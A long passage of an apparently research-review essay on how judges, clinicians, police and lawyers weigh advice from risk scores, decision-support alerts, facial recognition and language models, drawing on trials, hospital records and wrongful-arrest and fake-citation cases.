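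Unlike a motivated reasoner, a judge who follows a recommendation for cover may know that she is doing so to avoid blame. But if she already wants to release a defendant, the same recommendation could supply the justification that Kunda thinks motivated reasoners need, and she might then come to believe that he is safe. To distinguish cover from motivated reasoning, a court could show some judges only the score and others both the score and the recommendation, and ask all of them to estimate the risk. If the recommendation served only as cover, it would change their decisions but not their estimates.

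### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used instrument, by providing it in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings. It scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying.

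Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). The judge's decision agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

Counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' preprint show that the judge moved towards the recommendation, whether it was for or against cash bail. The table gives the share of cases in which the judge required cash bail.

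| | Instrument recommended cash bail | Instrument recommended a signature bond |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the recommendation | 43% (149 of 344) | 15% (89 of 599) |
| Judge saw the recommendation | 52% (173 of 335) | 11% (70 of 613) |

The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases overall, with or without the recommendation, so the instrument affected which defendants had to pay but had little effect on how many.

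Randomisation also helps with the selective labels problem. Nobody can count the defendants who had to pay bail needlessly, because nobody knows how they would have behaved on a signature bond. But random assignment means that the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If one group has more such people on signature bonds, it must have fewer needlessly paying bail. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing how many errors either group had.

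Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the judge decided who should pay bail with and without the recommendation. Following the instrument automatically would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. The researchers also asked Llama 3, an older open language model, to decide from the instrument's inputs, and its decisions were too harsh in the same way.

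This result may differ from the mid-Atlantic one, where the algorithm beat most judges, because the comparisons were different. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate equal, while the Wisconsin comparison took the instrument's recommendations as they stood. The instrument recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, against the judge's 25%, so some of its extra errors may come from a strict threshold rather than poor ranking. The Wisconsin researchers could show that the unaided judge was better than the instrument only for someone who considers needless bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that leads to a new crime. For someone less worried about needless bail, the data did not show which was better.

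Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the instrument was available and 58% when it wasn't. Most of this difference came from cash bail of $500 or less, which 30% of these defendants got with the instrument and 19% without it. Yet across all defendants, 28% committed new crimes with the instrument and 27% without it. There were no significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

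The researchers offer two tentative explanations. Rates of missed court dates rose only modestly with the instrument's scores, so the judge may have learned little from the scores. Bail may also have little effect on behaviour, since the researchers estimate that the bail decision would change how only about 5% of defendants behave. If the first explanation is right, a judge who gave the scores little weight was weighing them correctly and wasn't showing automation neglect, which means giving advice less weight than it deserves.

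The trial is a limited test of how judges use advice. The prosecution and defence also saw the scores in half of the hearings, so some of the effect may have come through their arguments. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the published data came from one judge, who saw the instrument only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might give less weight to a score that is missing from half the cases than to one that comes with every case. The 2025 analysis also covered only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

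### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Judges are starting to use language models as well as risk scores. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's total. The researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT, which draws on Pakistani statutes and court rulings. They randomly divided the judges into three groups. One got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work, one got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and one got only the general course.

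Judges who received the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as judges who had the assistant but took the general course. Districts with more judges who had the specific training also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Judges did not report spending more time on legal research or administrative work.

To check whether the faster decisions were worse, the researchers looked at appeals and written judgments. Appeal rates fell slightly where exposure was higher. Judgments by judges with access contained more text that appeared to be AI-generated, but their quality, as rated by a language model that experts had validated, was if anything slightly better. The researchers found little sign of a change in gender or religious bias in the judges' language.

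None of these measures shows how a judge weighed the evidence. A losing party may decide not to appeal because an appeal costs too much, or because a well-written judgment looks hard to overturn. In the DLawBench tests, models built competent legal arguments on a client's one-sided account. If JudgeGPT did the same with a summary that favoured the plaintiff, the judgment might read better and be less likely to be appealed, but be less fair to the defendant.

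In the chat logs, judges mainly used the assistant for legal research and help with writing. Specific training shifted them towards tasks such as improving or summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where the answers are harder to check. This shift probably reduces the risk of relying on an invented precedent. It may not reduce motivated reasoning, since a judge who has already chosen a verdict can use the assistant to argue for it more persuasively. Researchers could use the logs to check whether judges asked for arguments on both sides or only for the side they adopted, but they would also need to know when each judge had made up her mind.

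### What judges say about scores

Interviews can reveal uses of an instrument that its designers never intended. Albright cites studies by Angèle Christin and Dasha Pruss that found a gap between the intended and actual use of algorithms. Pruss interviewed judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk assessment instrument for sentencing, and found that most of the judges ignored it. Court records would show only that the instrument had little effect. Pruss attributed the judges' behaviour less to distrust of algorithms than to the way courts were organised, including how information about the instrument reached judges.

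The sociologist Sino Esthappan, who interviewed judges about risk scores in bail hearings, described judges relying on the scores in some cases and setting them aside in others. This could be selective adherence or even motivated reasoning, if judges rely on scores that support what they already want to do. It could also be good judgment, since a judge may have sound reasons to trust a score for a shoplifter and doubt it for a man accused of threatening his wife, if many such threats are never reported to the police and so never enter the data.

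The reasons judges give are better evidence of which considerations exist than of which ones decided a case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they set bail by considering factors such as the defendant's record, job and local ties, but their decisions seemed to depend almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment on bail, a simple rule with two factors best described about three-quarters of the participants' decisions.

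These judges weren't necessarily lying, since according to Kunda people don't notice their own motivated reasoning. A judge who does know that she used a score to justify a decision she made for other reasons may not want to tell a researcher, so a denial is weak evidence either way. An admission is stronger evidence because she has little to gain from it.

Judges' stated reasons are most useful when researchers can compare them with decisions. Angelova and colleagues surveyed bail judges, whose answers matched their decisions in some respects. The better and weaker judges reported using the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, and their decisions showed the same similarity. That doesn't prove that every factor they named affected their rulings, but it makes their answers more credible than answers from interviews alone.

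### Do judges rely on advice too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance in courts. They point to frequent overrides, the small effects in Wisconsin and the instrument's declining influence in Virginia. They also cite a review of 22 studies in which risk assessment instruments were associated with somewhat less imprisonment, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Lay people in laboratory bail experiments likewise changed few of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's.

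The review is convincing that judges do not over-rely on these instruments by using them as a substitute for thinking. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released over half of the defendants whom an algorithm recommended detaining. The greater problem there was that most judges departed from the advice in the wrong cases.

Protection from blame is a separate issue, and the review does not discuss Albright's work. In Kentucky, a recommendation changed many decisions even though it gave judges no new information about the defendant. Whether this was over-reliance depends on why the judges had been setting bail. The recommendation may have corrected a distortion if fear of blame had led them to set bail for people they thought safe, but if they had good reasons for setting bail, it may have led them to ignore those reasons. Albright's estimates of how often judges changed their decisions can't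 show which of these happened.

Low average reliance can also hide selective use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ideology can distort how judges assess evidence and precedents, in experiments and in real cases without AI. Suppose a judge wants to be lenient in half of her cases and harsh in the other half, and follows the instrument only when it supports the decision she already wants. She would override it often, and her decisions would be the same as if she had never seen it. A trial like the one in Wisconsin would find no effect on her decisions, even if she cited the instrument in every ruling it supported.

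## What clinicians do with decision support in daily practice: hospital records

In routine care, clinicians override most drug alerts, and they often leave their plans unchanged after a language model warns them of a problem. Many of the drug alerts are irrelevant, but most of the language-model warnings that reviewers checked were sound. Hospital records cover real patients and errors that arose in practice, but they usually contain only the advice and the final decision, so it is hard to tell whether a decision reflects good judgement or habit.

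### Drug alerts and alert fatigue

Hospital software checks prescriptions and interrupts the doctor when it finds a possible problem, such as an allergy or two drugs that interact. A 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system. The median was 87%.

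Doctors who override 87% of alerts may be judging them well or dismissing them at random. At one medical centre in the review, doctors got an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant. Suppose a doctor sees 100 such alerts, eight of which matter, and overrides 87. If she reads each one carefully, all 87 could be insignificant, but if she dismisses them at random, she will override about seven of the eight that matter.

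Alert fatigue is the loss of attention from seeing too many alerts. The review cites evidence that the more alerts clinicians get per visit, the less attention they pay to each one. Giving less weight to an alert that is usually wrong is good Bayesian reasoning. It becomes automation neglect when the experience leads a doctor to discount a different alert that is usually right. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that could prevent harm. The medical centre withdrew its system and chose its alerts more selectively, which cut their number by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept them.

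Clinicians are sometimes right to ignore an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists a reminder to check a newly admitted patient's home medicines that also goes off when an outpatient doctor opens the record. Dismissing it is sensible in that case but still counts as an override.

Sepsis alerts can also provide little information. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when researchers tested it independently. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An alert based on such a model might go off for 40% of patients with sepsis and 24% of those without, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. If 5% of patients on a ward have sepsis, an alert should raise a doctor's estimate of the chance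 that a patient has it from 5% to only 8%.

One way to keep doctors from overlooking important alerts is to make them look different. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The gap may partly reflect how serious the problems were, since the most serious ones belong at the highest level. Mandatory alerts also leave doctors little choice, so the 97% doesn't show that they were persuaded.

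### What a record of agreement leaves out

Agreement is as hard to interpret as disagreement. Suppose a log shows that a doctor's final diagnosis matched an AI system's label on 90 of 100 X-rays. She might have reached all 90 without help, or she might have disagreed at first in 20 of those cases and then changed her mind. Changing her mind would be good judgement if the system had picked up something she had missed, but automation bias if she had dropped sound evidence of her own.

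Three kinds of extra data would help to separate these possibilities:

- The doctor's diagnosis before she saw the label would show how often she changed her mind.
- Similar cases in which the system ran but she couldn't see its output would show how often she would have agreed anyway.
- A test that every patient received, whatever the doctor decided, would show whether her changes were improvements.

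Hospitals rarely have the third kind, because a patient sent home without a scan may never get a firm diagnosis. Court records have the same gap for defendants in jail.

### Breast screening and colonoscopy

Randomised trials in routine care can compare patients screened with and without AI. In the Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading by two radiologists. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

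If radiologists had accepted the system's false alarms uncritically, more healthy women would probably have been recalled for unnecessary tests. The equal figures for healthy women are therefore some evidence against automation bias. But these figures are totals, so false alarms caused by following the AI could have been offset by others it prevented. The totals also can't show how often radiologists overruled the system or who was right when they did. The trial compared two ways of organising screening, not one radiologist's decisions with and without a flag.

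Colonoscopy is a simpler comparison, because the AI marks possible growths on live video and the doctor can look again at once. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. Checking a mark takes little effort, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people made better use of an AI's explanations when checking was easy.

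Regular use of AI may also make the doctor's own judgment weaker evidence. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' detection rate without AI was 28.4% before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so something else may explain the difference. If the decline is real, these doctors would be right to rely on the AI more than before, but they would be less able to notice when it failed.

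### Who orders more scans and who orders fewer

Decision support for CT scans tells a doctor whether guidelines recommend a scan for a patient like hers. The EmbED study, which K. Bookman and colleagues published in 2017, tracked its introduction in emergency departments. Relias Media's *EHR Reminders Nudge ED Physicians to Right Size Imaging Usage* gives the results for 235,858 visits. Doctors who had ordered the most scans cut their orders by more than 14%. Those who had ordered the fewest ordered 29% more neck scans and 46% more scans for blood clots in the lung, but their orders for brain scans didn't increase. Doctors who had ordered an average number of scans didn't change how many they ordered.

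A commentary in NEJM suggests that the increase among low users was probably appropriate. The pattern counts against strong selective adherence. If doctors followed only the advice that suited their habits, those who liked scans would have accepted recommendations to scan and dismissed the others, and their orders would not have fallen.

Chance could also produce this pattern. Suppose a doctor normally orders 10 neck scans per 1,000 patients but happens to order 7 in the period before the software arrives. Researchers would class her as a low user and record a 43% rise when she returned to 10. High users' rates would appear to fall for the same reason, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Researchers could largely avoid this problem by using one earlier period to classify doctors and another to measure their baseline rates. They would also need to know which patients needed scans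 to judge whether the extra ones were appropriate.

The timing of a before-and-after comparison can also mislead. *Implementation of Electronic Clinical Decision Support for Radiology Referrals* (2026) reports that CT scans fell from 44 to 40 per 100 emergency visits during an education campaign, before the software went live, with no lasting further fall afterwards. Anyone who compared only the year before the campaign with the year after the launch would have credited the software with the drop.

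A randomised trial avoids both problems. Researchers who ran such a trial reported in Radiology Today that decision support reduced inappropriate orders by 6%. They expected this to save little money because the software often recommended a different expensive scan. They concluded that doctors are "reluctant to go without an image when they want one".

A doctor can want a scan without wanting a particular result. *Increased Computed Tomography Utilization in the Emergency Department* (2017) argues that emergency doctors order CT scans partly to sort patients by risk and decide where to send them next. A doctor who ignores advice against a scan may want reassurance before she sends a patient home, which could be sound caution or a wish to protect herself from blame. AI that reads images can also increase demand for scans. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*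 (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) reports a simulation in which emergency physicians became more willing to order chest CT after seeing an AI's reading, though every reading was correct.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Some of the most detailed records of language-model advice come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. In 2024, these officers could click a button to get advice from GPT-4o on the notes they had typed.

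In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these visits. In 62% of them, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. The reviewers considered the advice harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of those (58%) that advice appeared in the final notes. Yet when the clinician's original notes contained a risk to the patient, the advice led to a full or partial correction only 22% of the time.

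The clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice over good may only reflect that they kept their original plans. When the researchers re-examined the cases they had classed as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as advice endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changes nothing after such advice appears to have adopted it, while the same inaction after a helpful correction looks like rejection.

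Suppose clinicians keep their plans 78% of the time, whatever the model advises. If two-thirds of the harmful advice endorsed existing errors and the rest urged new ones, about 59% of it would end up in the notes. Nobody has reported what share of the harmful advice actually endorsed existing errors across all 115 cases. Agweyu and colleagues also point out that they can't know what a clinician was already thinking but had not yet typed.

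In 2025, Penda introduced a version that checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red light but could then carry on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by OpenAI, covers 39,849 visits during the rollout. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", recording the lights without showing them.

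At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red light. Later, the figure fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the lights and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. The comparison suggests that 60% of visits would have ended without a red light anyway. Without the group that couldn't see the lights, one might have credited the tool with all 80% in the other group.

The lights alone had made little difference. The improvement came after Penda fixed delays in the software, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues on visits left in red. A clinician might therefore have followed a warning because she found it convincing or because she wanted a better ranking. The second motive would fit McLaughlin and Spiess's theory of penalties for overriding advice.

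Independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in its users' records. They also found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red light for diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended in green. These figures include visits where the clinician never saw the light. A red light was therefore a useful sign of error, but a clinician who left it red was not always wrong.

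*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a larger 2025 trial that measured patients' health, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Nobody got extra incentives to follow the AI's advice. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

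The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the decisions the panel criticised. Much of the problem may have been that clinicians took only part of good advice, which a count of overrides would miss.

Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit or none.

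### Plans before and after advice in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, collected much of the data that hospital logs lack. At two Nigerian clinics, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a plan, read a language model's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient, and later judged both plans without being told which was which. For ethical reasons, the health workers' plans didn't affect treatment, so they had less at stake than usual.

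The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported a model error in 0.5%.

The physicians improved little with the advice. Before it, 38% of plans lacked a medicine the patient should have received, and the advice reduced this share by 2.5 percentage points. It had no measurable effect on missing or incorrect diagnoses.

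The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered a test. About 11% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had abnormal results. The workers' original plans, their revised plans and the physicians' plans would each have missed nearly all of these cases. In an ordinary record, everyone would have appeared to agree that these patients didn't need a test.

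Judging plans from notes alone gave a more favourable result. Academic doctors also compared the notes for 59 patients, chosen mainly because the physicians had rated the plans as harmful or very different from each other. The academics found errors in a smaller share of the revised plans, a drop of 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be chance. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about long-term risks, or that the physicians may have had a better idea of what would work for the patient. The fall in errors that Korom and colleagues found may depend partly on their reviewers having seen only the notes.

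### What the clinician hoped to find

Hospital records contain only hints of what a clinician wanted to be true. One hint comes from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, judging by the published counts, about 4% of the rest.

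If a patient has taken a drug before without trouble, that is evidence that it is safe for them, though weak evidence if serious harm is rare. But a doctor may also want the alert to be wrong because the patient is asking for a drug that has worked before. The record shows the earlier prescription, but not which of these reasons influenced the doctor's decision.

Penda found another possible motive while testing its tool. If a warning arrived after a clinician had explained the plan to the patient, the clinician could find it uncomfortable to change the plan. Penda therefore made the tool check the notes earlier in the visit, before the clinician had committed to a plan in front of the patient.

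Asking doctors why they override an alert doesn't reliably reveal their motives. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of these overrides, they chose one of three reasons from a menu: they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Such menus don't include wanting to put off the problem as a reason, and few doctors would write that in a patient's record. If Kunda is right, a doctor who wants to put off the problem might sincerely believe that she only wants a second reading.

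A hospital could check whether doctors who promise to repeat a measurement do so, and whether they do it less often at the end of a busy clinic. It could also compare how doctors respond to flags and "clear" labels when wards are full and when they are empty. If doctors dismissed more flags and accepted more "clear" labels when wards were full, motivated reasoning would be one explanation. Another would be that they believed the flags just as much but required a higher risk before using a scarce bed. To tell these apart, the hospital would have to use the software to record doctors' risk estimates before and after they saw the advice.

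## Documented failures and the rules that rely on a human reviewer

When a decision based on AI advice goes badly wrong, the lawsuit or ruling that follows can show what evidence people had and what they did with it. The records are especially detailed for wrongful arrests after facial recognition and for court documents that cite cases an AI system made up. In both kinds of failure, someone was supposed to check the AI's output, a safeguard that several laws also rely on.

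### A "93% match" in Florida

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a young girl to leave with him. A sergeant at another police agency ran images of the man through a facial recognition system, which searches a database of photographs for the most similar faces. The sergeant reported a "93% match" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Police arrested Dillon the following August, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

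Dillon is now suing. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which gives only Dillon's side, the lead investigator knew of several reasons to doubt the match.

| Evidence pointing away from Dillon | What the investigator allegedly did with it |
|---|---|
| The restaurant manager said the suspect was a regular customer | Left this out of the warrant application, along with the distance to Dillon's home |
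| Licence plate readers in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the date of the crime | Requested the search, then left out the result |
| Dillon said he had never visited the city and had a scar from his hairline to his nose | Told him "I'm convinced it's you", did not check the footage for the scar, and left out the call |
| The image was a poor photograph of a screen, with the face turned and partly in shadow | Did not mention its quality |

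The judge who signed the warrant did learn that the manager had picked Dillon's photograph from a set of six. That identification added little to the software's match, although it looked like separate evidence. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and police had chosen the other five because they resembled Dillon, so the manager was likely to pick him even if he was innocent.

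Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the match alone gives a 40% chance that Dillon was the culprit. Suppose also that the manager would pick Dillon 80% of the time if he were the culprit, 10% of the time if he were an innocent person chosen at random, and 60% of the time if he were an innocent lookalike.

- A judge who treats the line-up as independent evidence gives it a likelihood ratio of 8 and becomes 84% sure.
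- A judge who knows that software chose Dillon for his resemblance uses a ratio of about 1.3 and becomes 47% sure.
- Suppose that judge also learns that the culprit was a regular customer, which has a 1% chance of being true if Dillon did it and a 50% chance if someone else did. The estimate falls to about 2%.

The first judge's mistake is signal dependence neglect. The investigator's reasoning is harder to classify. He may have shown automation bias by reading "93%" as a 93% chance of guilt, when the score only measures how similar two images are. But he told Dillon he was convinced on the day he received the match, before the line-up and the plate search, so he may also have discounted later evidence because he had already made up his mind, or because he wanted to solve a crime against a child. The complaint describes the omissions as deliberate. If they were, he may have recognised that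 the evidence weakened his case.

### A "100% match" in Nevada

In September 2023, facial recognition software at a casino in Reno identified Jason Killinger, a delivery driver, as a man the casino had banned for sleeping there. The police officer who arrested him wore a body camera, which recorded the officer's reasoning at the time. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes the officer telling Killinger that he might have a "doppelgänger running around" but that the two faces were "strikingly similar".

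Killinger says he offered several forms of identification, a pay stub and his vehicle registration. The officer concluded that he was one man with two identities. Killinger also says he was accused of getting a fake driving licence with help from a friend at the licensing office. If so, evidence of his innocence was treated as evidence of another crime, which resembles a coherence shift. Fingerprints eventually cleared him.

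The officer had no obvious stake in Killinger being the banned man, so misplaced trust is a more plausible explanation than motivated reasoning. He testified that his department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He has since been trained in facial recognition and said he would not make the same decision again.

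His testimony may be incomplete, because an officer facing a lawsuit has reason to blame custom and training. The plaintiffs do too, since US law makes it hard to hold a city liable for one officer's mistake unless a policy, a custom or poor training caused it. A federal judge has ruled that the officer is immune from the claim over the arrest itself but that Killinger can sue the city. The case was still going in October 2026, when Burt (2026) reported on the city's possible liability in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

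Police have also overlooked plainer mismatches. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, describe the arrests of a man eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, and of a woman who was eight months pregnant. In another case, police didn't wait for DNA and fingerprint results.

### How a match changes what people see

Experiments suggest that the software's answer affects how similar the faces look to officers who compare the photographs themselves, even though these officers may think they are checking the software.

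Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some pairs came with a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same, and the labels shifted their answers by a full step. Volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, so they were still looking at the photographs, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match.

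Volunteers said they had more trust in computers than in people at this task, but the labels had the same effect whether volunteers were told they came from a computer or a person. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people follow suggestions in general than that they defer to machines.

It is reasonable for an officer to be readier to see a match after a reliable system reports one. But an investigator is wrong to count the software's match and the officer's agreement as two independent findings. Choosing a reviewer who is unusually good at recognising faces might not solve this problem. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants leaned towards the decision of a supposed expert, and those who were better at recognising faces leaned just as much.

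A suggestion can also change how similar two faces look without changing the final choice. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 members of the public a suspect and three lookalikes. None of the lookalikes was the suspect, and each had a randomly assigned confidence score.

| Confidence score | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
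|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The score affected how similar a face looked to participants but not which face they picked. All three scores were high, so participants may have seen little reason to prefer one, and most remembered the details poorly when tested afterwards. More worryingly, 110 of the 149 participants picked somebody, although the right answer was "none of them".

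In another task, participants most often picked the lookalike who they were told had committed similar crimes. A criminal record can be relevant to guilt, but it is not evidence of whether two photographs show the same face. If the record influences an examiner's comparison and a jury then hears about both the record and the comparison, the record counts twice.

The order of search results can bias professionals too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Some examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the list so that they can't infer anything from the order.

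Haste may make the problem worse, since *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on an algorithm when they had less time. But haste can't explain the Florida case, where the investigator applied for a warrant more than seven months after receiving the match.

### Cases that never existed

Language models sometimes produce citations to court cases that don't exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such invented material. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) reports that the database contained 1,598 cases in early July 2026. By 10 October it had grown to 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal data vendor.

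In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline argued that a passenger had sued it too late. The passenger's lawyer used ChatGPT to find rulings against that argument and cited several that ChatGPT had invented. He later testified that when he couldn't find one of them, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases either, and the judge asked for copies. The passenger's lawyer then went back to ChatGPT and filed the text it produced.

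Trust in ChatGPT or haste could explain the first filing. The lawyer said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could make up a case, and if so, it was sensible to guess that the cases were "unpublished". Neither explains the second filing as well, because by then the other side and the judge had both raised doubts. In June 2023 the court fined the lawyers $5,000, finding bad faith based partly on "acts of conscious avoidance". Conscious avoidance means suspecting that something is wrong and choosing not to find out, whereas motivated reasoners, on Kunda's account, sincerely believe they have been fair.

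It is hard to tell whether a lawyer failed to notice that a case was invented because it helped the client. Nearly every invented case in a lawyer's brief will support the client, but this would be true even if the lawyer had no bias, because lawyers ask for cases that help their side and leave out the ones that don't. To test for bias, researchers could give lawyers a memo with invented cases on both sides and see whether they check the unhelpful ones more carefully. Engel and Glöckner's results with student advocates give some reason to expect that they would.

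A later case comes closer to showing people keeping a conclusion after losing the evidence for it. According to Vaquill, lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. The lawyers may have believed the law was on their side anyway, but they no longer had the authority they had offered for it.

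UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which specialist legal research systems that look up real documents still produced false or unsupported material at rates of 17% to 33%. Lawyers have more reason to trust these systems than general chatbots, so they may be less likely to check their output.

Judges have made similar mistakes. In July 2025, US District Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order blocking a Mississippi law after lawyers pointed out that the order named people who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, he said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that the court had released an early draft before the usual checks.

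On that account, nobody compared the AI's output with the other evidence, so the problem was not that the judge gave it too much weight. The remedy is to make sure the check happens rather than to teach people about bias. Suttle also mentions a possible failure in private dispute resolution, in which the courts annulled a Quebec arbitration award that appeared to be largely drafted by AI.

### Why the number of cases is not a rate

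These cases show that a trained person can act on an AI's output despite having strong evidence against it, but they can't show how often this happens.

The Florida complaint reports 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States. Most wrongful arrests may never become known, because a defendant has to learn that police used facial recognition before anyone can blame it. The small count therefore does not show that they are rare, even though the Florida system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021 for crimes in Maryland, and she spent six months in jail. Her case became public almost five years later.

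The known cases are also a biased sample of what happens after a false match. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up, but witnesses may make this mistake less often after false matches in general. When a witness rejects the suggested face, police are less likely to make an arrest, so the case is less likely to become known.

Official accounts can also change. In March 2026, police in Fargo, North Dakota, said they had used the right safeguards before the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent more than five months in custody. A week later, MPR News (2026) reported that the police chief had apologised for mistakes in the investigation.

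The citation database has the same limits. Charlotin states that it does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. Of the 1,492 US cases that Vaquill counted in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The count may have risen because more lawyers are using AI or because judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes, so lawyers could even have become more careful over the same period.

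### Rules that assume an attentive reviewer

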